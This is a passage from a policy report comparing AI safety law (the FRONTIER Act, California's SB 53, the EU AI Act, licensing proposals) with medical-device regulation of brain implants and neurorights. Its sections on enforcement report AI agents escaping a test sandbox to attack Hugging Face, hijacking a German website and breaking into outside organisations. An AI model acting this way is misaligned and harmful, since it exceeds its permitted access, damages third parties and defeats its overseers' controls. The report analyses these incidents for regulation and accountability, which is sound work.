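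| **EU AI Act** | The AI Office, if the company's safety report mentions the flaw | The European Commission | No fixed emergency timetable |

Anthropic's framework is weaker here than its language about blocking deployment suggests. A developer would have to publish a system card when it deployed a model, not two weeks earlier, and the provision on dangerous models refers to models "as deployed". So the agency might first read about the failed test on the day the model is released. An evaluator with access to the model could report the problem sooner, and lawmakers could add an earlier deadline, but the June text doesn't contain one.

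The FRONTIER Act could work in time. If the evaluator took three days to conclude that the risk was imminent and another three to refer it, the Secretary would still have eight days to act. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the flaw, though the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The company would have 10 days after receiving the order to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A mistaken order could therefore delay the launch by 45 days without a judge considering whether it was justified. The Secretary would at least have to send Congress the reasons for the order within three days.

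The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass casualties or huge losses. Under a literal reading, a serious risk that exists today meets the definition, even if any harm is months away. The company might argue that no disaster is imminent, since the flaw is fixable and nobody is planning an attack, but on this reading the disaster itself need not be imminent. The wording gives the Secretary more freedom than the word "imminent" implies, and Congress should decide whether it wants that.

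The company's duty to report incidents would not help in this case. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the FRONTIER Act's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, which is a real improvement on SB 53. But a model that fails a planned test has not been stolen, escaped or caused harm, and the category for deceptive models excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke. Commerce would therefore depend on the evaluator to report the failure. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes section 8 as the only way any federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. This would protect companies from conflicting orders, but if the Secretary hesitated, nobody else in the executive branch could act.

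European officials might learn of the problem from the report that signatories of the code of practice send before release. But evaluating the model and discussing remedies with the company could easily take more than two weeks. Even a quick restriction would apply only in the EU, and somebody elsewhere could still use the model to attack a European grid.

### How regulators approve brain implants

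An implant maker, by contrast, may not proceed until a regulator has had a chance to object. In the United States, a company that wants to test a risky implant on people must apply to the FDA for an investigational device exemption, which permits the use of an unapproved device in a trial. The FDA has 30 days to object, and an ethics board must also approve the trial. Researchers use small early trials mainly to check for surgical complications and technical faults. They then run a larger pivotal trial, like the one Neuralink can now begin, to test whether the implant helps patients.

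Before a company can sell a high-risk implant, it must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for a particular use. Reviewers weigh the probable benefits against the probable injuries for the patients who would receive it. Their decision applies only to the use they reviewed. In 2025, for example, the FDA cleared a thin electrode film from the US company Precision Neuroscience to record and stimulate the brain's surface for up to 30 days. That clearance doesn't allow the company to sell the film as a permanent implant for controlling a computer.

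Some devices qualify for faster review. In April 2026 the FDA gave its Breakthrough Device designation to CorTec's Brain Interchange, a closed-loop implant intended to help people recover movement after a stroke. Dhawan explains that the designation brings priority in the queue, senior reviewers and more frequent meetings, but doesn't lower the standard of evidence. A small company benefits most when reviewers catch a flaw in its trial design months before it would have led to a rejection.

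The FDA continues to supervise implants after they are sold. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries within 30 days, or within five working days if they need to act urgently to prevent serious harm. The FDA can require further studies, order a recall, or suspend or withdraw its approval. Stopping an implant may hurt people, because removing it takes surgery and its user may depend on it. A software fix or closer monitoring may therefore be better than a recall. The AI Kill Switch Act also takes users' dependence into account, since a developer might have to move them to a backup system or an earlier model before shutting down an AI system.

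China's regulator approved the NEO implant through a special review for innovative devices. To qualify, a device's main working principle must be new to China, and the applicant must hold a Chinese patent on its core mechanism. The American designation instead selects devices for life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions, so the Chinese programme is more openly a tool of industrial policy. According to Dhawan, the Chinese procedure took an average of 180 days to approve innovative devices in 2024, about half the usual time, while the American equivalent takes just over 300 days at best.

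These averages include many kinds of device, so they do not show that China demanded less evidence for NEO than the FDA would have. China's health insurance authority also gave NEO a billing code within 48 hours of approval, because it had defined the payment category a year earlier. Few patients could afford such surgery themselves, so the billing code may affect access as much as the approval did. At least part of the speed came from preparation, and American agencies could prepare in the same way without relaxing any standard.

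### What AI law could borrow

The part of medical device law most useful for AI is the requirement to get permission before a trial. The FDA controls the first use of an implant in a person, which may be years before anyone can buy it. Most AI proposals focus on public release, but a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. It would also suit AI to widen access gradually, as implant makers do when they move from a handful of patients to a pivotal trial. A developer could give a model to a few security teams and study what they found before giving it to more people.

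For devices with frequent software updates, the FDA can also approve a plan that lists future changes and the tests each must pass. The maker then does not have to apply again for changes that follow the plan. A similar plan for AI models could set the clear thresholds OpenAI wants for when a new version needs another evaluation.

The idea of an intended use is much harder to transfer to AI models. A trial can establish whether NEO helps paralysed people grasp objects, but no trial could establish that a model is safe and effective for everything people will try, including writing software, tutoring children and planning chemistry experiments. The FRONTIER Act's evaluators would still have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA applies a similar test, which is workable because it covers a defined use and a defined group of patients. Auditors have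 no special competence to weigh benefits against risks of this kind, for example to decide how much saved office work would justify a tiny chance of a pandemic.

A brain implant trial with a few dozen patients will probably reveal a common complication, but no practical number of test conversations with an AI model will reveal a disaster that follows one conversation in a billion. Some users will also spend weeks looking for a way around a model's safeguards, whereas patients don't try to make their implants fail. And most of the potential victims of a misused model haven't agreed to the risks, unlike people who volunteer for brain surgery.

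Device approval also leaves the reuse of neurodata unsettled. Dhawan notes that patients often sign once for their treatment, research with their recordings, and commercial uses such as training AI. They could instead decide on each separately and change their minds later, which makes sense for a device that records for years. The FDA has had an agreement on device cybersecurity with the US cybersecurity agency since 2018. Dhawan would also extend it to the health department and the Federal Trade Commission so that the agencies could coordinate rules on keeping and reusing neurodata. They could begin without a new law, but the agreement couldn't create powers that none of them already has.

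### The argument for licensing

Some members of Congress want AI systems to be approved before release. Representative Pramila Jayapal would require every AI company to obtain a public charter and renew it every 10 years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would impose a pause on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process was running, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

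A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 stops just short of requiring approval before release, because developers would not have to pass the tests it requires. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that they would have to take part in Department of Energy testing before deployment and hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

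The argument for licensing has four premises: some models could cause enormous and irreversible harm, tests can identify those models before release, competing companies will sometimes release them anyway, and stopping a model after release would be too late. If all four are true, a public authority should have to approve a model before its release.

Developers themselves supply evidence for the premise about harm. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. A criminal could do great damage with a tool like Mythos, and this risk doesn't depend on the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world, which Trump called a "hoax" in September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*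 (2026).

#### Can anyone measure the danger?

The premise about testing is the weakest. Khan points out that there are no agreed measures for loss of control or for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Even tests for cyber and weapons-related abilities lack agreed methods. OpenAI's blueprint proposes that CAISI develop measures of self-improvement later, in cooperation with the companies it would be measuring.

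Supporters of licensing can argue that ignorance is a reason for caution, and that device law already makes the manufacturer supply the evidence. This works for implants because manufacturers can find out what evidence would be enough. Without a standard for that, officials could grant or refuse licences according to which companies they liked, and their decisions would be hard to challenge. Anthropic's option of limiting the agency to listed violations reduces that danger, though it leaves the public dependent on the evaluator's judgement. For now, licensing is easier to defend for cyberattacks and biological weapons than for loss of control, because testers in those two areas can at least check whether a model completes a dangerous task.

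#### Protection for the largest companies

Statements from AI company leaders support the premise about racing. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all backed slower development, and each has an obvious reason not to slow down alone. But a licence could protect those companies from newcomers. Khan compares mandatory audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier.

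The usual answer is to exempt smaller companies, but this can exempt dangerous models too. The FRONTIER Act would require a licensed evaluator only if a developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing would be exempt from this requirement however dangerous its models were, although the Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it. Because the danger depends on what a model can do, it would be better to help newcomers by paying for their tests than by exempting them.

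#### The cost of waiting

After release, an emergency order may be enough to stop a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can cut off users quickly. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and no order will get every copy back. The case for requiring approval before release is therefore much stronger for publishing weights than for launching a new hosted chatbot.

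Delaying a release also hurts people. A model that finds software flaws can help engineers repair them, and a model that helps medical researchers may lead to a treatment sooner. If AI reviews took the 180 to 300 days Dhawan gives for innovative devices, competitors might well have overtaken a model by the time it was released. A short review with early access for trusted partners would reduce the harm, since security teams could repair vulnerable software during the review. The White House order is right to take this approach, even though it makes participation voluntary for companies.

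A short review still needs a rule for what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Under OpenAI's rule, the company can release the model, so an overworked agency approves it by default. Under a licensing rule, the company has to wait until the agency decides. The licensing rule is better for steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights of a model that may help make weapons, provided that the legislature funds an agency able to meet its deadlines. For an ordinary update to a chatbot, the harm from delay would often outweigh the benefit of review.

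### Models that stay inside the company

A rule about release does not cover a model that its developer never releases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so no release review would have covered that use of them. A strict licensing law could make this problem worse by giving a company a reason to keep its best model internal and use it to build the next one.

The proposals differ widely in how they treat internal use. OpenAI's would require evaluation before public release and separate periodic assessments of powerful internal systems, but those assessments would not give anyone the power to stop the systems. Anthropic's June framework would require a public risk report at least every six months, which would cover internal models if they were substantially riskier than those on sale. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would send the government a summary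 of internal risks about every three months, and the Secretary could suspend internal use or development. This is the broadest power of the three, but its value depends on somebody noticing dangers that arise between reports.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a more direct control on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his outline includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. The outline also includes a possible 60-to-90-day wait before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Some safety experts object that the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Casar still wants a ban.

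A waiting period would be difficult to enforce because ordinary programming can also help build a model's successor, as when an engineer asks the model to fix a bug in the company's training software. Inspectors could more easily check a limit on something measurable, such as the computing power a company gives to a new model's research agents.

The law would also have to define when internal use begins. The first surgery is a clear starting point for an implant, but developers test unfinished versions of a model throughout its training, so no single day marks the change from experiment to use. A practical starting point would be when the company first lets the model act outside an isolated test environment. That rule alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the models broke out of such an environment. Officials would also have to inspect the isolation before the tests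 began, much as the FDA reviews a trial plan before the first operation.

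## Penalties, lawsuits and duties to people harmed

Approval rules and emergency orders don't help people whom a system has already harmed. The law can respond to that harm with punishment, compensation or repair. Punishment is usually a fine paid to the state, so a public authority normally has to seek it. Compensation goes to the victim, who usually has to sue for it. Repair means undoing the damage or fixing its cause, for example when a court orders a company to secure its tests or a manufacturer replaces a broken implant. Depending on the law, either a victim or an authority may be able to ask for repair.

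A law can provide for penalties, lawsuits or duties to people harmed without providing for all three. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek a fine. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that the only others who can sue under the Act are safety employees who suffer retaliation. If a developer ignored its own safety framework and its agent wiped a hospital's records, the hospital would receive none of the fine and would have to sue for compensation under ordinary negligence or contract law.

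### What the maximum fines amount to

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that hides a serious incident faces no fine under that section. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version allowed fines of $10 million.

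The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaching most duties and up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Wilfully defying an emergency order would also be a crime. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU can fine a provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently breaks the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

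The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $109 million a day or $4.5 million an hour. At that rate, its revenue for the year would be $40 billion. This is probably a little high, since sales grew during the year, but it is close enough for a comparison.

| | Maximum fine | Time OpenAI needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
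| **SB 53** | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| **FRONTIER Act, most duties** | $1 million per violation per day | 13 minutes for each day of violation |
| **FRONTIER Act, emergency orders** | $10 million per violation per day | 2.2 hours for each day of violation |
| **EU AI Act** | 3% of the previous year's turnover, here $1.2 billion | 11 days |

Whether a fine deters a company also depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule and how likely it is to be caught. A company that cared only about money would break a rule whenever its gain exceeded the fine multiplied by the probability of paying it. If a new model would raise OpenAI's revenue by 5%, obeying a safety rule that delayed the launch by two weeks would cost the company about $76 million.

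One SB 53 fine could not outweigh that even if the company were certain to pay it. Two weeks of ordinary FRONTIER Act fines would total $14 million, also too little. Two weeks of fines for defying an emergency order would total $140 million, enough to deter the company if it thought it had a better than 54% chance of paying. The EU's maximum fine would deter it at a probability of just over 6%.

The 5% is an assumption, and authorities rarely impose the maximum. But a company may fear the publicity of a breach, or criminal charges, much more than the fine. OpenAI also reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, so any fine would come out of its investors' money. Even so, under any plausible assumptions, SB 53's $1 million penalty is too small to be a financial deterrent for a company of this size. The penalty is useful because it lets the attorney general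 bring a case and ask a court to find that the company broke the law.

### California's case over the Hugging Face attack

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the July attack on Hugging Face resulted from a test for which OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the models could hack, but only inside the isolated environment.

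SB 53 did not require a report of the attack, so Attorney General Rob Bonta based his November suit on older, more general laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the suit's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it develops and tests models and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harmful condition that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

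Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. The complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing. Not all of these were cyberattacks, and they support foreseeability only if OpenAI knew or should have known about enough of them before July. One incident in the complaint, in which models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, happened in June.

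OpenAI objects that every major laboratory has the same problem. This is relevant to what a careful developer could have done, but it isn't a complete defence, because US courts have long accepted that a whole industry can be careless.

The outcome of the nuisance claim is harder to predict. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for creating a nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes, and the companies later agreed to pay $305 million to help address it. Oklahoma's Supreme Court took a narrower view of nuisance in 2021, when it threw out a judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson. OpenAI can argue that its agents damaged particular computer systems, not a community. California can reply that the danger extends to anyone with a server on the internet and outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

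The suit asks for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's business and the foundation that controls it. If the court counted 80 violations, the two together would owe $400,000, or about five minutes' revenue. If it counted each of the more than 17,000 automated actions in the Hugging Face attack, they would owe at least $85 million. Courts can find a large number of violations when a company misleads people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 deceptive communications.

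The state also wants the court to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. An order to change its practices could matter more than the money, because it would make OpenAI's safety promises enforceable. Hugging Face would gain little, because the suit seeks the return of money that OpenAI obtained through unfair competition, and Hugging Face's losses are of a different kind. It would probably have to bring its own claim to recover the cost of cleaning up.

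No court has ruled on any of this. Other states are also investigating, and Alabama's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the same attack (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, before the attack, over harm it attributes to ChatGPT. The lawsuit's ten counts include negligence and strict liability, and it seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). It also names Sam Altman as a defendant, which puts his own money at risk as well as the company's.

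### The EU's research exemption

The European Commission could impose a much larger fine than California could, but it has not opened a formal case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked them for information and was assessing their replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the replies arrived on 24 November.

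The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. Apollo Research reads the exemption as covering work done before a model is deployed, even internally, but considers the legal position of general-purpose models used inside a company uncertain. Because of the exemption, some lawyers think the Act did not apply to OpenAI's test at all.

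A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* takes a middle position. The Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, which the official says happened with Hugging Face. This makes sense as policy, since a research exemption is meant to protect experiments, not to remove protection from the people they harm. The text of the Act supports this position less clearly, because the exemption depends on whether the model is on the market, not on where its effects are felt.

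The Commission has two better arguments. The first is that at least one of the models was already public, as CBS News reported, so OpenAI cannot easily claim it had not yet reached the market. OpenAI might answer that the version without filters was a different product that it never sold. The second is that the Act also requires companies that sell the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. The offence would then be a poor risk assessment, and the Commission could cite the escape as evidence.

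The Commission may also have to show that a failure continued past 2 August 2026, because its power to fine model providers began on that date, after the attack. It does have an incident with a clear European victim. In the spring, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and used it as a message board. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* confirms that OpenAI has since sent a report about it.

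### Why blame is hard to assign

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had broken into Hugging Face in the same way, it would probably have been a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That law generally requires someone to have gained access intentionally. The agents chose the target, but a court cannot fine or imprison them, and the employees it could punish did not make that choice. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm that would be blameworthy if a person had done it, but no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

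The gap is narrower than it looks, because people made many of the decisions that led to the attack. Someone designed the test, someone approved running it without filters, others built the isolated environment, and others were supposed to monitor it. Each may have reasonably relied on the others. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, which long predates AI. Bovens describes several ways to deal with it: hold the organisation responsible as a whole, hold its leader responsible for everyone's actions, treat every member as equally responsible, or judge each person by their own contribution.

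Holding OpenAI responsible as an organisation works best here. An investigator may never establish which engineer's mistake mattered most, but the company could have changed the test, the environment and the monitoring. Judging individuals is still useful where somebody ignored a specific warning, but punishing whoever was on duty would mainly teach staff to keep quiet about mistakes.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the people who contributed to the harm work for different companies. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had broken into three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek reports that a configuration error by Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had given the model real internet access when it was supposed to be in a simulation. Anthropic had supplied a model that would attack real systems if it had access to them, so both companies contributed to the break-ins.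 The three organisations had no contract with either company, so they would first have to find out which one to sue.

A legislature could adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the damage its escaped agents cause even if it was not careless. Victims would then not have to prove carelessness. The law has long treated people who keep wild animals in a similar way. The developer can control the test and buy insurance, and the victim can do neither. However, strict liability also makes careful developers pay, and it may discourage tests that reveal dangers before release. That is a good reason to limit it to harm outside the company, so that developers could test as much as they liked provided they paid for any such harm.

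### When an implant says the wrong thing

Speech implants raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose a paralysed man is telling a nursing supervisor about his carer. He tries to say "She sorted my pills", but the synthetic voice says "She stole my pills", and the carer loses her job before anyone discovers the mistake. There is little precedent for such a case. The best-known court ruling on a brain device, Chile's 2023 decision against the headset maker Emotiv, concerned data.

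The carer could first consider suing the user for defamation. The claim should fail if the decoder produced the accusation by mistake, because the user never chose to make it. The claim is stronger if he saw the sentence on his screen and didn't correct it, although someone who communicates slowly needs a fair chance to do so. If he meant to say it and later regretted it, he is responsible like any other speaker.

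The case is hardest if he privately suspected her and the implant picked up the thought. This is plausible, because Kunz and colleagues found that a decoder trained on attempted speech can also respond to inner speech. He would have thought the words without deciding to say them. The law normally leaves people free to think unkind things about others, so it should treat a leaked thought as a failure of the device.

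A claim against the manufacturer of a speech implant would focus on design and warnings. The company could have made the implant wait for the user to confirm each sentence before speaking it, or indicate when two sentences were almost equally likely. Leaving out the confirmation step isn't automatically a defect, because it slows the conversation that the implant is meant to enable. The implant could require confirmation only when the decoder's confidence is low.

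Device law may also block the claim. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars many state-law claims about devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Patients can still sue over breaches of the FDA's requirements.

The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, and a court can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. But the rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not a lost job or reputation, so the carer would need to rely on national negligence or defamation law.

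If another company wrote the decoder, she might argue that its language model favoured common phrases too strongly over the brain signal. The clinic might be at fault if it skipped a recalibration or never taught the user how to correct a sentence. An expert would need the recorded signals and the probabilities the decoder gave each sentence to tell these explanations apart. A user who switched on a privacy mode like T15's would protect his neurodata but might lose the only evidence that the words weren't his.

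The manufacturer should be liable to the carer first, since it chose the decoder, designed the correction step and usually controls the records. It can then recover money from the decoder's developer or the clinic if they caused the error. The user should be liable only for what he tried to say or knowingly left uncorrected. Manufacturers could also let each user keep a short, encrypted log that only the user can open, which would preserve the evidence without giving the company a permanent record.

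### When support for an implant ends

A company with no money cannot pay the compensation it owes, and an implant may outlast its maker. Second Sight, a California company, sold the Argus II, a retinal implant for people with a rare form of blindness, which the FDA approved in 2013. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a processor worn on the body, and 60 electrodes on the retina turned the images into patterns of light. More than 350 people received the company's retinal implants.

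Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 to concentrate on a brain implant, and dismissed most of its staff in 2020. In 2022, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* described the consequences for users. When Jeroen Perk's external processor broke, the company could not replace it, so he had to find a spare through other people. Ross Doerr's doctors wanted an MRI scan to check for a brain tumour but could not get the safety information they needed from the company. Some users' implants no longer worked, and they had to choose between leaving them in and having surgery to remove them.

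A 2022 report in *Nature* described patients whom other implant makers had also left without maintenance or updates. Curtis, who represents UNESCO in New Delhi, cites their situation in *Safeguarding human agency in the age of neurotechnology* as evidence of serious gaps in regulation.

A trial can end badly for a participant even when the device works. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an experimental implant from the company NeuroVista that warned her of approaching seizures. After NeuroVista ran out of money, surgeons removed the device in 2013, although she wanted to keep it and had offered to buy it. She said afterwards that she had lost part of herself. Leaving an unsupported device in her brain could also have been dangerous, so the trial's organisers had no good option by then. They would have needed to arrange money to support the devices before the first operation.

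The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of research ethics, now calls on sponsors and researchers to arrange in advance for participants to keep a treatment that has helped them and is reasonably safe. They should explain these arrangements when asking for consent. An ethics committee can approve exceptions. The declaration is not a law, and a start-up that runs out of money may be unable to keep its promise.

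Reformers have proposed three ways to back the promise:

- **Insurance.** The maker pays premiums, and the insurer covers repairs or removal if support ends. A policy that paid out only on bankruptcy would not have helped Argus users, because Second Sight never went bankrupt. It raised more money and merged with another company in 2022. The policy would have to cover a decision to abandon a product.
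- **Maintenance funds.** The maker deposits money for each patient with an independent trustee. If upkeep cost $5,000 a year for 20 years, the fund would need up to $100,000 per patient, compared with about $150,000 for an Argus II. That would be hard for a small company, so public health systems might have to share the cost.
- **Open specifications.** The maker publishes its connectors and communication standards, or leaves its designs and software with a third party that releases them when support ends. Pacemakers already use standard connectors, so a surgeon can often attach one company's new pulse generator to another's old leads. Open designs are cheap to provide, but somebody still has to make the parts, keep the software secure and get a regulator's approval for changes.

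These work best together, since money cannot buy repairs that nobody knows how to make, and a published design does not pay an engineer.

Governments require little of companies that stop supporting brain implants. Since January 2025, EU law has required device makers to give authorities and the hospitals they supply six months' notice before they stop supplying a device, if stopping could cause serious harm. The notice gives doctors time to look for alternatives, but the rule does not require anyone to maintain implants already in people's heads. In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on neurotechnology ethics. In the United States, the FDA does not generally require a company to set money aside for long-term support before it approves a device.

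Regulators could ask for proof of such funding when a company applies to begin a human trial. The company has few patients at that stage, so the deposit would be small. It also has a strong reason to agree, because it cannot operate on anyone without the regulators' permission.

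## Mental privacy and the dispute over new rights for the brain

Brain implants raise the question of what their makers may learn from the brains they record. Some scientists and lawyers have called for neurorights, new legal rights that specifically protect the brain and mind. Others think existing rights would be enough if courts and regulators applied them. The choice affects accountability because it helps determine whether the person recorded, a public official, or nobody can challenge a company over its use of neurodata.

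### Four overlapping ideas

The debate uses four main terms. Each example below violates one of them and, on a narrow reading, leaves the other three intact.

- **Mental privacy** is the control people should have over access to their mental states, as Wajnerman Paz describes it in *Is Your Neural Data Part of Your Mind?* (2021). A headset maker violates it by working out from a customer's recordings that she is depressed and telling an insurer.
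- **Mental integrity** is protection of the mind against harmful interference. A careless software update to a brain stimulator violates it by leaving a patient, who freely chose the treatment, apathetic for a week. Nobody has learned anything about him.
- **Cognitive liberty** is the freedom to decide what happens to one's own consciousness, including whether to use technology that changes it. A government violates it by banning a safe meditation headset, even though it neither reads nor alters anyone's mind.
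- **Freedom of thought** is the freedom to think without compulsion or punishment. A court violates it by jailing a man who told the police that he sometimes fantasises about robbing a bank. He revealed the thought voluntarily, and nobody tried to change it.

Under broader definitions, freedom of thought and mental privacy overlap. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz, interviewed in UOC's *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, argues that freedom of thought should also forbid others to reveal or alter a person's thoughts without permission. Under that definition, a company that secretly decoded a patient's inner speech would violate both rights.

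The outcome of a case can depend on whether the court treats a police brain test as an invasion of privacy or a violation of freedom of thought. Governments may restrict privacy for reasons such as investigating crime, but freedom of thought is absolute under international human rights law, as Alegre points out in *The United Nations Has Sounded the Alarm on Mind-Reading Tech*. A court could therefore excuse an invasion of privacy if the police had a good enough reason for the test, but it could not excuse a violation of freedom of thought for any reason.

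An inference about someone's mind can also do harm when it is wrong. Alegre describes the case of Aditi Sharma, whom an Indian court convicted of murder in 2008 after a brain test supposedly showed she had direct knowledge of the crime. She later got bail pending an appeal, amid doubts about the evidence, and in 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled against forcing such tests on suspects. If the test was wrong, a law that protected only true information about the mind would not have protected her.

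### The proposals of 2017

Two groups made the best-known proposals within months of each other. The bioethicist Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno proposed four rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Psychological continuity would protect people's sense of remaining the same person when a device changes how their brain works. Rita Leggett felt she had lost part of herself when surgeons removed her seizure-warning implant, which suggests the kind of harm this right is meant to prevent.

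The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues, known as the Morningside Group, set out four priorities in *Nature*: privacy and consent, agency and identity, fair use of mental enhancement, and protection from bias. They wanted companies to treat neurodata as private unless a person chose to share it, and they likened restrictions on its sale to the ban on organ sales. Wajnerman Paz examines the group's suggestion that the law should treat neurodata as part of the body.

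The Chinese company MATRIX is developing a platform that would pay people for access to their sleep recordings, according to Mediafax's *Dispozitivele care monitorizează creierul sunt folosite pentru antrenarea AI, fără știrea utilizatorilor*, a Romanian report on an investigation by the journal *Science*. A rule that treated brain data like organs could forbid that trade even if the sellers understood it and wanted the money. Such a rule would protect mental privacy by restricting people's choices about their own data.

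Yuste's list later grew to five neurorights. Huxiu's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026), a Chinese article on the neurotechnology industry, lists fair access to enhancement among them. Unlike the others, this right is one a government cannot secure just by forbidding interference. It would have to pay for devices, control their prices or limit who could use them, and a legislature is better placed than a court to make such decisions.

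### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv case

In October 2021, Chile amended its constitution to require that scientific and technological development respect people's lives and their physical and psychological integrity. The amendment also directs legislators to especially protect brain activity and information derived from it. Horiuchi (2026) notes in *Governing Mental-State Inference* that this sets a direction for later laws but does not give detailed rules on inferences about the mind.

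Guido Girardi, a physician who had championed the amendment as a senator, then bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) explains that users could get their own recordings only by buying a "Pro" licence, and Girardi chose the free one. Emotiv kept his recordings in its cloud and would keep them even if he deleted his account. Its privacy policy also allowed it to share them for purposes he had not specifically approved. José M. Muñoz, who wrote the article, contributed to a brief supporting Girardi in court.

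In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled that Emotiv had violated Girardi's constitutional rights. It ordered the company to delete his recordings and told the health and customs authorities to check whether the headset complied with Chilean rules.

The ruling concerned consent and the reuse of data, and nobody had to show that Emotiv had read Girardi's thoughts. A court applying an ordinary constitutional right to privacy might well have reached the same result. Supporters of neurorights can still point out that the amendment drew attention to the problem and that an individual could go to court without waiting for a regulator.

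Emotiv's practices were still not transparent everywhere after the case. In 2026 the company acknowledged that it was using customers' recordings, among other data, to develop an AI model of the brain. According to Mediafax, Emotiv updated its privacy policy after *Science* asked about this, and the policy now says the company uses anonymised data if users consent.

### Four American definitions

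By February 2026, Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut had passed laws on neurodata, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026). The laws define neurodata differently, so the same recording may be protected in one state but not in another.

| State | What the law protects | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| **Colorado**, from August 2024 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system that a device can process | Neurodata counts as sensitive only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification |
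| **California**, from January 2025 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system | Excludes anything inferred from non-neural information |
| **Montana**, from October 2025 | Data from neurotechnology, under a law on genetic privacy | Applies to a narrow range of companies, and excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation |
| **Connecticut**, from July 2026 | Measurements of the central nervous system | Excludes the peripheral nerves |

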